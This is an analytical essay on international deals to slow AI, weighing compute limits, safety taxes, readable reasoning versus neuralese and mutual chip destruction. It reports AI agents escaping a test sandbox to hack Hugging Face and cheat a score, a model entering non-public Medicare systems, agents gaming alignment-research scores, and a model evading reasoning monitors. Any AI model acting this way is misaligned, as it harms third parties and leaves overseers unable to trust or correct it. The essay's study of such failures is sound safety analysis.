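However, people can't do everything in advance. If a model starts deceiving its developers during the explosion, somebody has to notice and stop it then, and earlier research helps only if it has produced good alarms and a plan for using them. A 14-hour explosion could also let one project win before anyone else knows the explosion has begun. The low values in the last column are therefore too optimistic.

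A deal that kept the stock of chips level would avoid most of this loss, though better software would still make the eventual explosion somewhat faster. Each month of such a deal could be much less productive than a month of a deal that let compute grow, and people could still end up better off. Anyone who wants to justify letting compute grow has to show that the extra chips make each month considerably more useful.

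### Safety effort and the safety tax

The AI Futures Project argues that the number of years is an imperfect measure of a slowdown, because what people do during those years matters more. It cares most about how much relevant safety work gets done and how large a "safety tax" developers can accept, meaning the extra compute or lost performance that comes with using a safer kind of AI.

Safety effort, in this project, includes research done by AI systems as well as by people. A government that froze AI at a low level would have few useful AI systems to do this research, while one that allowed cautious progress up to the level of human experts could have millions. The effort also has to go into the right kind of system. If researchers had spent a long slowdown on safety before the transformer was invented, they might have had to discard most of their results afterwards.

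Kokotajlo compares the safety tax to the cost of seat belts and airbags. A car maker can't build a safe car without spending money on safety, and he thinks a company probably can't build an aligned superintelligence while going as fast as possible. The tax may be in money or compute, but it often adds time as well, since a model that needs more compute may have to train for longer. In a race, a company that accepts a large safety tax falls behind rivals that don't. Under a deal with inspections, governments can require every company to accept it.

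The project concludes that five well-used years could lower the risk of takeover far more than ten years at a low level of capability with no safety tax. It also concedes that a slowdown can do harm if it comes too early or governments manage it badly. Such a slowdown may use up political support or a country's lead over its rivals, and leave more chips in the world than before. Even so, the member who set out this argument thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

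More compute helps with both aims because companies can use it to run more AI researchers and to meet the extra compute needs of safer AI. Suppose a safe kind of AI needs ten times as much compute as an unsafe kind to do the same work. Plan A forecasts that the stock of chips will grow about a hundredfold in three years, so companies could use the safe kind and still have ten times their original capacity. If the stock stays level, using the safe kind leaves them with a tenth of their original capacity. Better software could make up the difference in about two years if it keeps improving threefold a year, as it has recently.

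A two-year delay is ruinous for a company in a race but much less harmful to governments that want to slow AI down. A fixed stock of chips therefore doesn't rule out a safety tax, unless the tax grows faster than permitted software can improve. The fixed stock mainly delays AI systems good enough to help with alignment, which matters a lot if the deal is likely to fail within a few years.

The safety tax also has a drawback that matters only if the deal fails. A project that switches from the safe kind of AI to the unsafe kind could immediately run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the larger the tax, the more a project gains by switching.

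### Readable reasoning and neuralese

The main example of a safety tax concerns how AI systems reason. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. For each one, it computes thousands of numbers and reduces them to a single choice. If the model works through a problem in text, its later steps build largely on the words it has already written, which a person or another AI can read. A model that reasons in neuralese passes its internal numbers directly from one step to the next. Those numbers can carry far more information than a word, so a smaller model might do the same work, but nobody can read them.

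Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests. A model that reasons in text might write that deleting the hardest test would be quicker, and a monitoring system could stop it before it deletes anything. If the same model reasoned in neuralese, the monitoring system could only detect the missing test afterwards. Such monitoring works only while the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers. But it gives developers a fairly easy way to catch bad intentions early, which they would lose if models reasoned in neuralese.

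The main safety argument for letting compute grow is that companies with plenty of chips can raise capabilities by running very large models that reason in text. With few chips, they have to rely on software improvements, and they would be tempted to use neuralese, in which models reason in vectors that people can't read. Astral Codex Ten expects companies under Plan A to keep reasoning readable because they would no longer be under pressure to race. The extra chips would let them do so without giving up capability.

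Davidson accepts this advantage but replies that developers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, because otherwise the world would have to ban a powerful and well-known technique forever. Under Plan A, developers use compute to build highly capable AI that reasons readably, hand over to it, and let it work out how to make neuralese safe. If governments restrict compute instead, developers start with less capable readable AI and develop neuralese with its help, on far fewer chips. He thinks the choice depends on how stable a pause can be when so much compute is available to fuel an explosion.

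His reply shows that readable reasoning only postpones the problem, but the delay could still be valuable, because a more capable assistant whose reasoning people can check would probably do better work on neuralese than a less capable one. People may also never need neuralese. In Plan A's best case, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, AI researchers replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind that people can prove things about. Davidson himself allows that an aligned AI might be able to enforce a permanent ban. But nobody can count on either outcome, so developers still need a way to deal with neuralese if the deal ends early.

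This is a weakness in the case for more compute. Safety methods that rely on readable reasoning help least when a deal fails, because companies in a race would have a strong incentive to switch to neuralese. In the earlier example, suppose a deal raises starting knowledge from 20 to 50 points, but 20 of the 30 new points apply only to systems that reason in text. If the deal fails and companies switch, only 30 points still apply. The two-week explosion then ends with 51 points, compared with 59 for the one-year explosion with no deal. If all the new knowledge still applied, the two-week explosion would end with 81.

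Plan A's researchers could guard against this by using part of the deal to work on methods that don't need readable text, such as interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean. They could also study small neuralese models under strict control. This would take some effort that might otherwise go into the systems companies use, but without it, the deal protects people mainly if it lasts.

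### Does research done in a pause carry over?

Some critics doubt that a pause would produce much alignment research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, and these critics say the work from that time was poor. On this view, alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, because many methods that make models more useful also make them easier to direct. If a pause slows both equally, it gains little, and the symmetry argument would apply to slowing down as well as to speeding up.

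The economist Robin Hanson is also sceptical, and wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that there is "little reason to think we are close to dramatic gains" in controlling AI. If no breakthrough is near, a short pause will probably end before one arrives. A reader agreed that brilliant new insights were unlikely, but thought that haste was making AI companies careless about applying the safety methods they already had. This reader attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to foolish mistakes. A pause could prevent some of these mistakes without any new science, provided companies didn't rush again as soon as it ended.

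Another reader, a machine-learning engineer, pointed out that capability research would continue too. AI companies have more ideas than they have the compute to test, so a ban on training runs would give their researchers time to catch up on new designs and find ways to make training more efficient.

These doubts support pausing late, when AI can do more of the research, rather than early. *AI pause the case for ASAP* reports that people often make this argument, and that they also fear two things: that governments will tolerate only a few months of pause, which would be wasted if used now, and that the public will turn against safety measures if an early pause seems unnecessary. The essay finds all this very questionable. Waiting for the last possible moment also requires people to recognise that moment, which is hard if dangerous systems can hide their capabilities.

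Supporters of an early pause add that almost nobody has seriously tried theoretical alignment research, so its lack of results is weak evidence of what a larger effort could achieve. If researchers turned out to need more advanced AI, governments could end the pause and let capabilities rise slowly, which would be easier if the stock of chips had stayed level.

Hanson's doubt is a stronger objection to a pause at today's level than to Plan A, which would pause when expert-level AI is available to do research. The historical argument is also less persuasive than it was in 2020, because researchers now have highly capable systems to study and don't yet understand them well. It is much harder to say how much of their work would apply to later systems. Findings about one model's quirks may be useless for the next generation, but better alarms, testing methods and rules for halting a training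 run would probably still be useful if the design changed.

### The case for waiting decades

Some people who expect alignment to be extremely hard want a much longer delay. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one participant suggested that researchers might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. Someone who believes this has little reason to hope that a few years with AI assistants will be enough, because people would first have to develop a theory and perhaps become wiser themselves.

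This participant hoped genetic or other technology would raise human intelligence, and wanted to leave the decision about superintelligence to the people who came later. One of Plan A's authors answered that an improvement across most of the population was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. Enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster. The author thought a few decades of delay could help in more ordinary ways. The public might become better informed, developers might have to prove that their systems are safe, and lie detectors or monitoring systems that protect privacy might become widespread.

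Another participant concluded that limiting chips would slow the leading AI companies, which depend on them, without slowing alignment theorists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, has long worked on the mathematics of alignment, which hardly requires chips. Plan A's growing stock of chips speeds up the kind of research this participant considers dangerous and does nothing for the kind that might help.

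The argument for abundant compute is much weaker if people most lack theory and institutions, since neither requires very large models that reason in text. It is stronger if people mainly need help from AI systems that do research, because a fixed stock of chips limits how much help they can get. The two camps therefore disagree about compute largely because they disagree about how alignment research will succeed.

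A very long delay is also risky. Astral Codex Ten points out that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent would continue during it. Unless governments stopped them, chips and algorithms would also keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on an ordinary university's equipment. Because of these risks, Astral Codex Ten favours a delay of decades at most. A limit on chip production would slow only part of the improvement in chips and algorithms.

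## What the events of 2026 show about response time and automated safety research

How well people would cope with a two-week explosion depends partly on how quickly they notice an AI system misbehaving, and partly on how much alignment research other AI systems can do in that time. Both were largely guesswork until 2026. Since then, two break-ins by OpenAI's models have provided real response times, and several groups have tested how well AI does alignment research.

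### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work in an isolated environment without internet access, but some got out, went looking for the answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that the agents were cheating to get a higher score, a familiar problem in AI training.

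The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

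Within hours, OpenAI staff had removed accounts the agents had created and begun to block the test throughout the company. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the model until 25 July, two weeks after the intrusion began, and it shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the security test, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked an internal server offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed its security tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating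 or why it mattered.

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

The incident slowed OpenAI's research. In an August post, OpenAI reported that many training and evaluation jobs were still on hold until it could move them to a more secure environment, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first. Business Standard reported that in September OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models after another escape. A leading company was thus willing to pause work for weeks while its rivals carried on, but two months of repairs had not prevented a similar failure.

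### Twelve weeks to reach a government

In the other case, nobody noticed at the time. In June, OpenAI was giving an experimental model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model gained access to non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records, according to a company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

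Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the events day by day, using documents released by the Australian parliament. The access happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's senior cyber security officials nine days after the email.

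Even then, the facts were not settled. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the late-September statement in IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

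### Comparing these delays with a two-week explosion

The table compares the main intervals with the two-week explosion that Davidson's figures imply if a deal fails in 2033.

| From | To | Days | Compared with two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face (20 July) | about 55 | 3.9 times as long |
| Monitoring alert (27 June) | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face (20 July) | 23 | 1.6 times as long |
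| Intrusion begins (11 July) | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face (20 July) | 9 | 0.6 times as long |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face (20 July) | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model (25 July) | 5 | 0.4 times as long |
| Access to the Medicare site (19 June) | OpenAI has a record of it (by 12 August) | up to 54 | 3.9 times as long |
| OpenAI has a record of it (by 12 August) | Email to Services Australia (10 September) | at least 29 | 2.1 times as long |
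| Email to Services Australia (10 September) | Prime minister's office learns of it (19 September) | 9 | 0.6 times as long |

A year-long explosion that ran 25 times as fast would last about 15 days. OpenAI would have spent nine of them, covering over seven months of the original year's progress, not knowing what its own agents had done. At the original speed, the same nine days would hardly matter, and even the 83 days between the Medicare access and the email would take up less than a quarter of the year. But those 83 days would be longer than the explosion of five to seven weeks that seemed more realistic after allowing for research steps that chips can't speed up.

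These comparisons are only suggestive, partly because nobody was treating the situation as an emergency. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to find the incident and at least four more weeks to report it, while its use of a general inbox added only a day and a half. A company that knew an explosion had begun would presumably watch its systems more closely and report problems sooner.

Automated monitoring could also save a lot of time. OpenAI later ran a reviewing system that it uses in its commercial products on records of the attack, and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it. After the alert of 27 June, staff found that the agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server, yet the people on call advised that the run could continue.

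Other differences make the comparison look too optimistic. These agents crashed a server and left records that investigators could read afterwards. An AI trying to stay hidden would probably be harder to find. Two cases also can't establish how long companies usually take to respond, especially since the news rarely covers incidents that a company stops within minutes and can't cover those that nobody discovers.

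Still, the cases suggest that the delay in understanding a problem would be the hardest to remove. OpenAI took weeks to understand what was wrong, partly because different teams held different pieces of the evidence, but it then took its first steps within hours. Faster software would reduce this delay only if people had decided beforehand which signs should stop a run and who could stop it.

### Alignment research with a score to improve

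AI systems might make up for slow human reactions by doing alignment research very quickly. The most encouraging evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to behave better.

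The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and ran each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then tested the retrained model on several published tests. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people experienced in AI safety research also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent, according to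 Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

The contest was uneven, however, because unlike the people, the agents could revise their methods after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore take the contest as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between agents and people.

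The methods may also have weakened the models in ways the scoring program missed. It rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the check was fairly coarse. The retrained models all passed it, even though they became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. Any one drop of that size could be chance, but a decline in all ten cases suggests that the methods caused a small loss of ability.

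Another experiment in the same work looks more like an intelligence explosion, in which a model has to align its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of behaviour. The version Anthropic released, with full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is impressively close for so little time, though Sonnet 5 had been working to improve its score on this same audit.

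If most alignment work were like this, a two-week explosion would leave time for a lot of it. But Chen and colleagues worry that harder failures may appear only when an AI has been working for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Two weeks is enough time for 672 half-hour trials run one after another, but for only four three-day trials. With more chips, a company could run thousands of the long trials in parallel, but still in only four rounds, so it could apply what it learned to a new round only three times. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

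### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when nobody can give them a reliable score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them, a topic close to alignment research. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

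The agents handled the engineering almost without help, though most of the colleagues Kirgis's group surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human graders later found, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent.

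This is a small study, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which did so well for Chen and colleagues, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task than with the model. Agents with a score to improve could find out within an hour whether an idea worked, while those that had to judge for themselves what would count as an answer accepted inadequate ones.

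Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of raising a known score. This matters for the symmetry argument, in which capability and alignment research speed up together. If capability research is mostly about raising scores and alignment research mostly isn't, AI will speed up capability research more.

Today's agents may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, which would begin only when AI could do most of the work of a human researcher. By then AI should have better judgement than Claude Opus 4.8, which is a good reason not to expect the same failures in 2033. But AI would still have to acquire that judgement, and training works best where developers can measure success. The gap between the two kinds of research could therefore persist even as AI gets better at both.

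### Who checks the automated researchers?

People would also have to decide which results to believe. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports on three trials of automated alignment research at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would.

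Chen and colleagues found less cheating, in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these cases were mild, such as retraining the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, and none of the methods they reported as successful came from cheating. But they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Honest mistakes by AIs that do safety research may be harder to deal with than cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training removes the mistakes human reviewers notice, so it tends to leave the ones they are least likely to catch. AIs that share the same training may also make the same mistakes, so a thousand studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one. In a short intelligence explosion, people might see many consistent results and conclude that a system was safe when all the results depended on one error.

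In an earlier study of automated alignment research, Anthropic concluded that designing good evaluations was replacing having and testing ideas as the hardest part of the work. While a deal lasts, people could usefully build reliable tests for dangerous behaviour, including tests that take weeks to develop and check. AI researchers could then use them from the first day of an explosion. But such tests can't cover failures that first appear in more capable systems.

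### How long will reasoning stay readable?

People can check an AI researcher more easily if they can read its reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the company acknowledged this kind of checking had become considerably harder. Monitorability is the extent to which a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Astra's was lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the decline can't be due only to Astra writing less.

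*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade its monitors both with and without encouraging it to. The evidence that it could comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company saw no sign of secret messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules. These findings are reassuring about Astra but less so about its successors, because as models improve, they will probably be able to do more tasks with little written reasoning, which would give monitors less to read.

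The implications for a deal depend on why monitorability fell. One possible cause is Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at its looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal calculations before writing the next word. The model can therefore do more of its thinking where nobody can read it, though it still writes out its reasoning and so falls short of full neuralese. The experts worried more about other companies copying the technique and taking it further than about Astra itself. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

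The other possible cause is that Astra is better at controlling what it writes. Forkast, a technology news site, reports that a measure of this ability rose from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra.

If the newer design makes models harder to monitor, governments could require companies to return to more readable models. Companies with plenty of chips could accept the loss of efficiency, which supports letting compute grow, as Plan A proposes. But if more capable models are better at controlling their written reasoning, returning to an older design would help much less. A very large model that reasons in text might then be no easier to monitor than a small one that doesn't, and extra chips would improve safety less than Plan A assumes. The published results don't show which cause matters more.

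Readable reasoning may also lose its value before any deal begins. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that within a year, companies will very likely no longer be able to rely on monitoring written reasoning as they do now. If so, this would happen in 2027, while Plan A would start shortly before 2030. The deal would then have to restore readable reasoning rather than preserve it, and developers would have to give up methods they had been using for years.

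The companies' intentions offer limited protection. In mid-2025, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. A little over a year later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI says that preserving readable reasoning remains a core aim of its research, and since the Hugging Face incident it has been expanding its monitoring of that reasoning to catch misbehaviour sooner. Its main plan for reacting faster therefore depends partly on readable reasoning, which its newest models provide less reliably. This strengthens Davidson's argument that developers will have to learn to align systems whose reasoning nobody can read, possibly earlier than he or the AI Futures Project assumed.

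## Plans worked out in detail, and what each leaves behind if it fails

Any deal to slow AI would depend on people and institutions that may react as slowly as OpenAI did in 2026. Several groups have described such deals in enough detail to ask what would happen to the chips, the algorithms and any secret projects, and what a rival could do on the day the deal ended.

The most detailed of these plans, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, is a story about what ought to happen. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the American government in the story makes only good choices, while every other government acts in its own interest. Writing the story year by year is a good test of consistency, because the writers have to explain why China would sign and where the chips would be in 2035, but a consistent story can still be unlikely. A critic of the plan found it hard to tell which parts were predictions and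 which were hopes.

### What Plan A does with chips and algorithms

The deal starts with the supply of chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, and nearly all are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would find most of the chips that have already been sold, because there are customer records and the largest data centres are too big to hide. The AI Futures Project expects this search to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

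According to 80,000 Hours, companies have to publish their algorithms, by contrast, including their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, though data centres that serve customers stay private. A consortium of governments then decides which methods are too dangerous to use. In a scenario set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works. American regulators object that safety tests done before a model's release would no longer mean much. Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents argue until both countries ban the method. By then researchers worldwide have read about it, so anyone who left the deal could start using it.

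Under this plan, algorithmic progress is held back, so companies improve their systems mainly by adding chips. New American data centres are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and new Chinese ones are in Canada. Their chips run only while receiving encrypted messages from the rival government. Chip factories, and the robots that build more factories, stay in special zones that the rival could easily destroy.

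Each country also keeps a reserve, called cold storage, which it would still have if the deal broke down. The reserves are divided roughly as the world's chips were before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. A member of the AI Futures Project suggests adding chips with a safe model permanently built into them. These chips could not run any other model, so they would remain useful after a breakdown without adding to the danger.

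### Why Plan A prefers chips to ideas

Governments can count and guard chips more easily than they can stop an idea from spreading. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising targets for inspection, partly because developers need it to build the most capable AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also describes workable ways to verify agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

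One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much progress would leak to secret projects. The estimates imply that if companies publish their algorithms, about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with a tenth of the progress from larger training runs. Under the strictest secrecy, with researchers and auditors cut off from the outside world for long periods, only 14 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak.

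Suppose a deal lets the leading companies raise their effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) a thousandfold. A secret project starts with 30 times less compute than those companies had before the deal, the handicap one of the plan's defenders expects. Leaks in the table are measured in orders of magnitude, so if two-thirds of a thousandfold gain leaks to the project, it improves a hundredfold.

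| Source of the companies' thousandfold gain | Secret project's gain | Secret project's effective compute, compared with the leading companies' before the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | 2-fold | one-fifteenth |
| Published algorithms | 100-fold | more than 3 times |
| Algorithms under strict secrecy | 2.6-fold | one-eleventh |

If the progress comes from published algorithms, the secret project passes the point where governments thought it necessary to stop. Keeping the algorithms secret would prevent this almost as well as relying on chips, but the same author estimates that people outside the sealed sites would then get essentially none of the information relevant to safety decisions, compared with 90 per cent under full publication.

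Kokotajlo expects publication to slow research as well, because companies have less reason to invest in ideas that rivals can copy. Critics reply that many researchers like to publish, and that DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let them publish to hire them. According to a participant in the forum discussion, one of Plan A's authors found this argument convincing and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

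Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion expected rules meant to limit algorithmic progress to slow it by no more than half. He imagined an American agency with 200 staff hearing that an Indian company's model seemed subtly cleverer after a small change in its training data. By the time the agency had raised the matter with India, companies in Europe and America would have copied the change. At the recent threefold yearly rate, ten years at half speed would still make algorithms about 240 times as efficient, and the world's stock of chips would have grown about 10,000-fold.

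Plan A also has to account for chips that inspectors never find. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of the chip stock would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The project's own median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. Its modelling gives a secret project roughly a 10 per cent chance of reaching AI at the level of top human experts, undetected, before 2040.

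As the world's stock of chips grows, a hidden cluster becomes harder to rule out. A cluster with 0.5 per cent of the world's compute in 2030 would have only 0.005 per cent after the stock grew a hundredfold, so inspectors would have to account for almost every chip to be sure it did not exist. The same growth would make the cluster less of a threat, provided the legal chips stayed under control.

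### Destroying the chips when the deal fails

Plan A accepts that a stock of chips this large would be dangerous if the race resumed. Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side threatens to destroy the other's new chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already described a related idea, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Plan A goes further by having governments agree in advance to make their data centres easy to destroy.

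This explains the odd locations. The United States couldn't defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, but it could have the equipment destroy itself before Chinese troops took it. China could do the same with a data centre in Canada if American troops came. The authors fear that if the data centres were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might successfully defend its own, or neither might bother to attack.

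One of three difficulties Davidson sees in his essay for Forethought is detecting a breach quickly and reliably. If an explosion takes a day or two weeks, a government that needs several days to notice may be too late, and the offending country may already have moved its best models and algorithms elsewhere. He particularly worries that a country could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system, and he proposes that all AI systems have safeguards against such work.

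Governments also have to act in time. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres, so that it can't defend them and delay their destruction. This becomes harder once a third power can start an intelligence explosion. If some of Europe's data centres are within China's reach and others within America's, the United States has to trust China to destroy the ones it can reach, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

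These two difficulties look less serious if some research steps take time however many chips there are. In an explosion lasting five to seven weeks, a three-day delay would be damaging but not fatal. Taking weeks to understand agents' behaviour, as OpenAI did, would still be far too slow.

Davidson worries most that a government might detect a breach of the deal, have the means to respond, and choose not to. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. If China destroys the American data centres, it will lose its own too. If it does nothing, both countries keep their chips and race. China will therefore respond only if it prefers the certain and immediate loss of its data centres to an uncertain risk of AI takeover.

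A simple inequality shows how much this demands. Let p be the chance of takeover if the race goes ahead on all the chips, and d the chance if China destroys them first. V is the value its leaders place on avoiding takeover, and C is the cost of the destruction. Leaving aside who would win the race, destruction is worthwhile only if:

(p − d) × V > C

V has to be more than ten times C if the leaders think destruction would lower the risk from 30 to 20 per cent, and more than a hundred times C if they think it would lower the risk by only one percentage point. So a government could have perfect evidence of a breach and still do nothing because it had stopped worrying about misaligned AI. Davidson points out that presidents change and that public support for a slowdown may fade.

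The agreed reserves also affect who would win the race, and they favour the United States. In 2040 China would have rather more than half as much compute as the United States (20 per cent of the world's total against 35 per cent), but after the destruction it would have only a tenth as much. Carrying out the threat to destroy the other side's chips would therefore improve America's relative position and worsen China's, which makes the American threat fairly believable and the Chinese one much less so.

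Davidson also worries about what happens if nobody carries out the threat. China would then enter the race with far more compute relative to the United States than it has today, and with the same algorithms. He thinks China could well win, and fears that this would lead to a worldwide dictatorship. He still judges that Plan A lowers the risk of AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

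### Why the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Under nuclear deterrence, neither side fires because the other would fire back, and that is the outcome everyone wants. Mutually assured compute destruction, however, requires somebody to attack the other side's data centres after a breach. The same reasoning leads each side to hold back even then, because it would lose its own data centres if it attacked.

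Nuclear powers also have a fairly clear signal of an attack, because radar can detect missiles and each side knows that the other can detect them. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan compares the AI case to relying on a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing to decide whether anyone has launched a missile. A typical dispute would be over continual learning, which a country might start using and call a harmless product improvement.

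The same critic fears that a country might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI risk. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by destroying everyone's chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that nuclear states can wait because they keep some weapons where they would survive a first strike. Data centres within a rival's reach would not survive one, which creates pressure to strike first or to react hastily to a false alarm.

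The critic also thinks governments would refuse to sign without a procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had considered adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but thought publication and the threat of destruction were already better than no deal. They may be better than an unrestrained race, but that is a less persuasive reason to let the stock of chips grow, because any unresolved dispute could end the deal while the stock is at its largest.

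Davidson's own remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat far more believable. But governments would have to trust AI with the decision before they had finished working out how to make it trustworthy, and a strike triggered by a false alarm would be much harder to stop.

The paper defends the arrangement as good for both sides. If either tries to seize data centres, the equipment destroys itself without any bombing, and both countries return to reserves of an agreed size. This answers the fear of a war over data centres fairly well, and the losses might be bearable early in the deal. But it doesn't answer Davidson's point about the cost, which grows every year.

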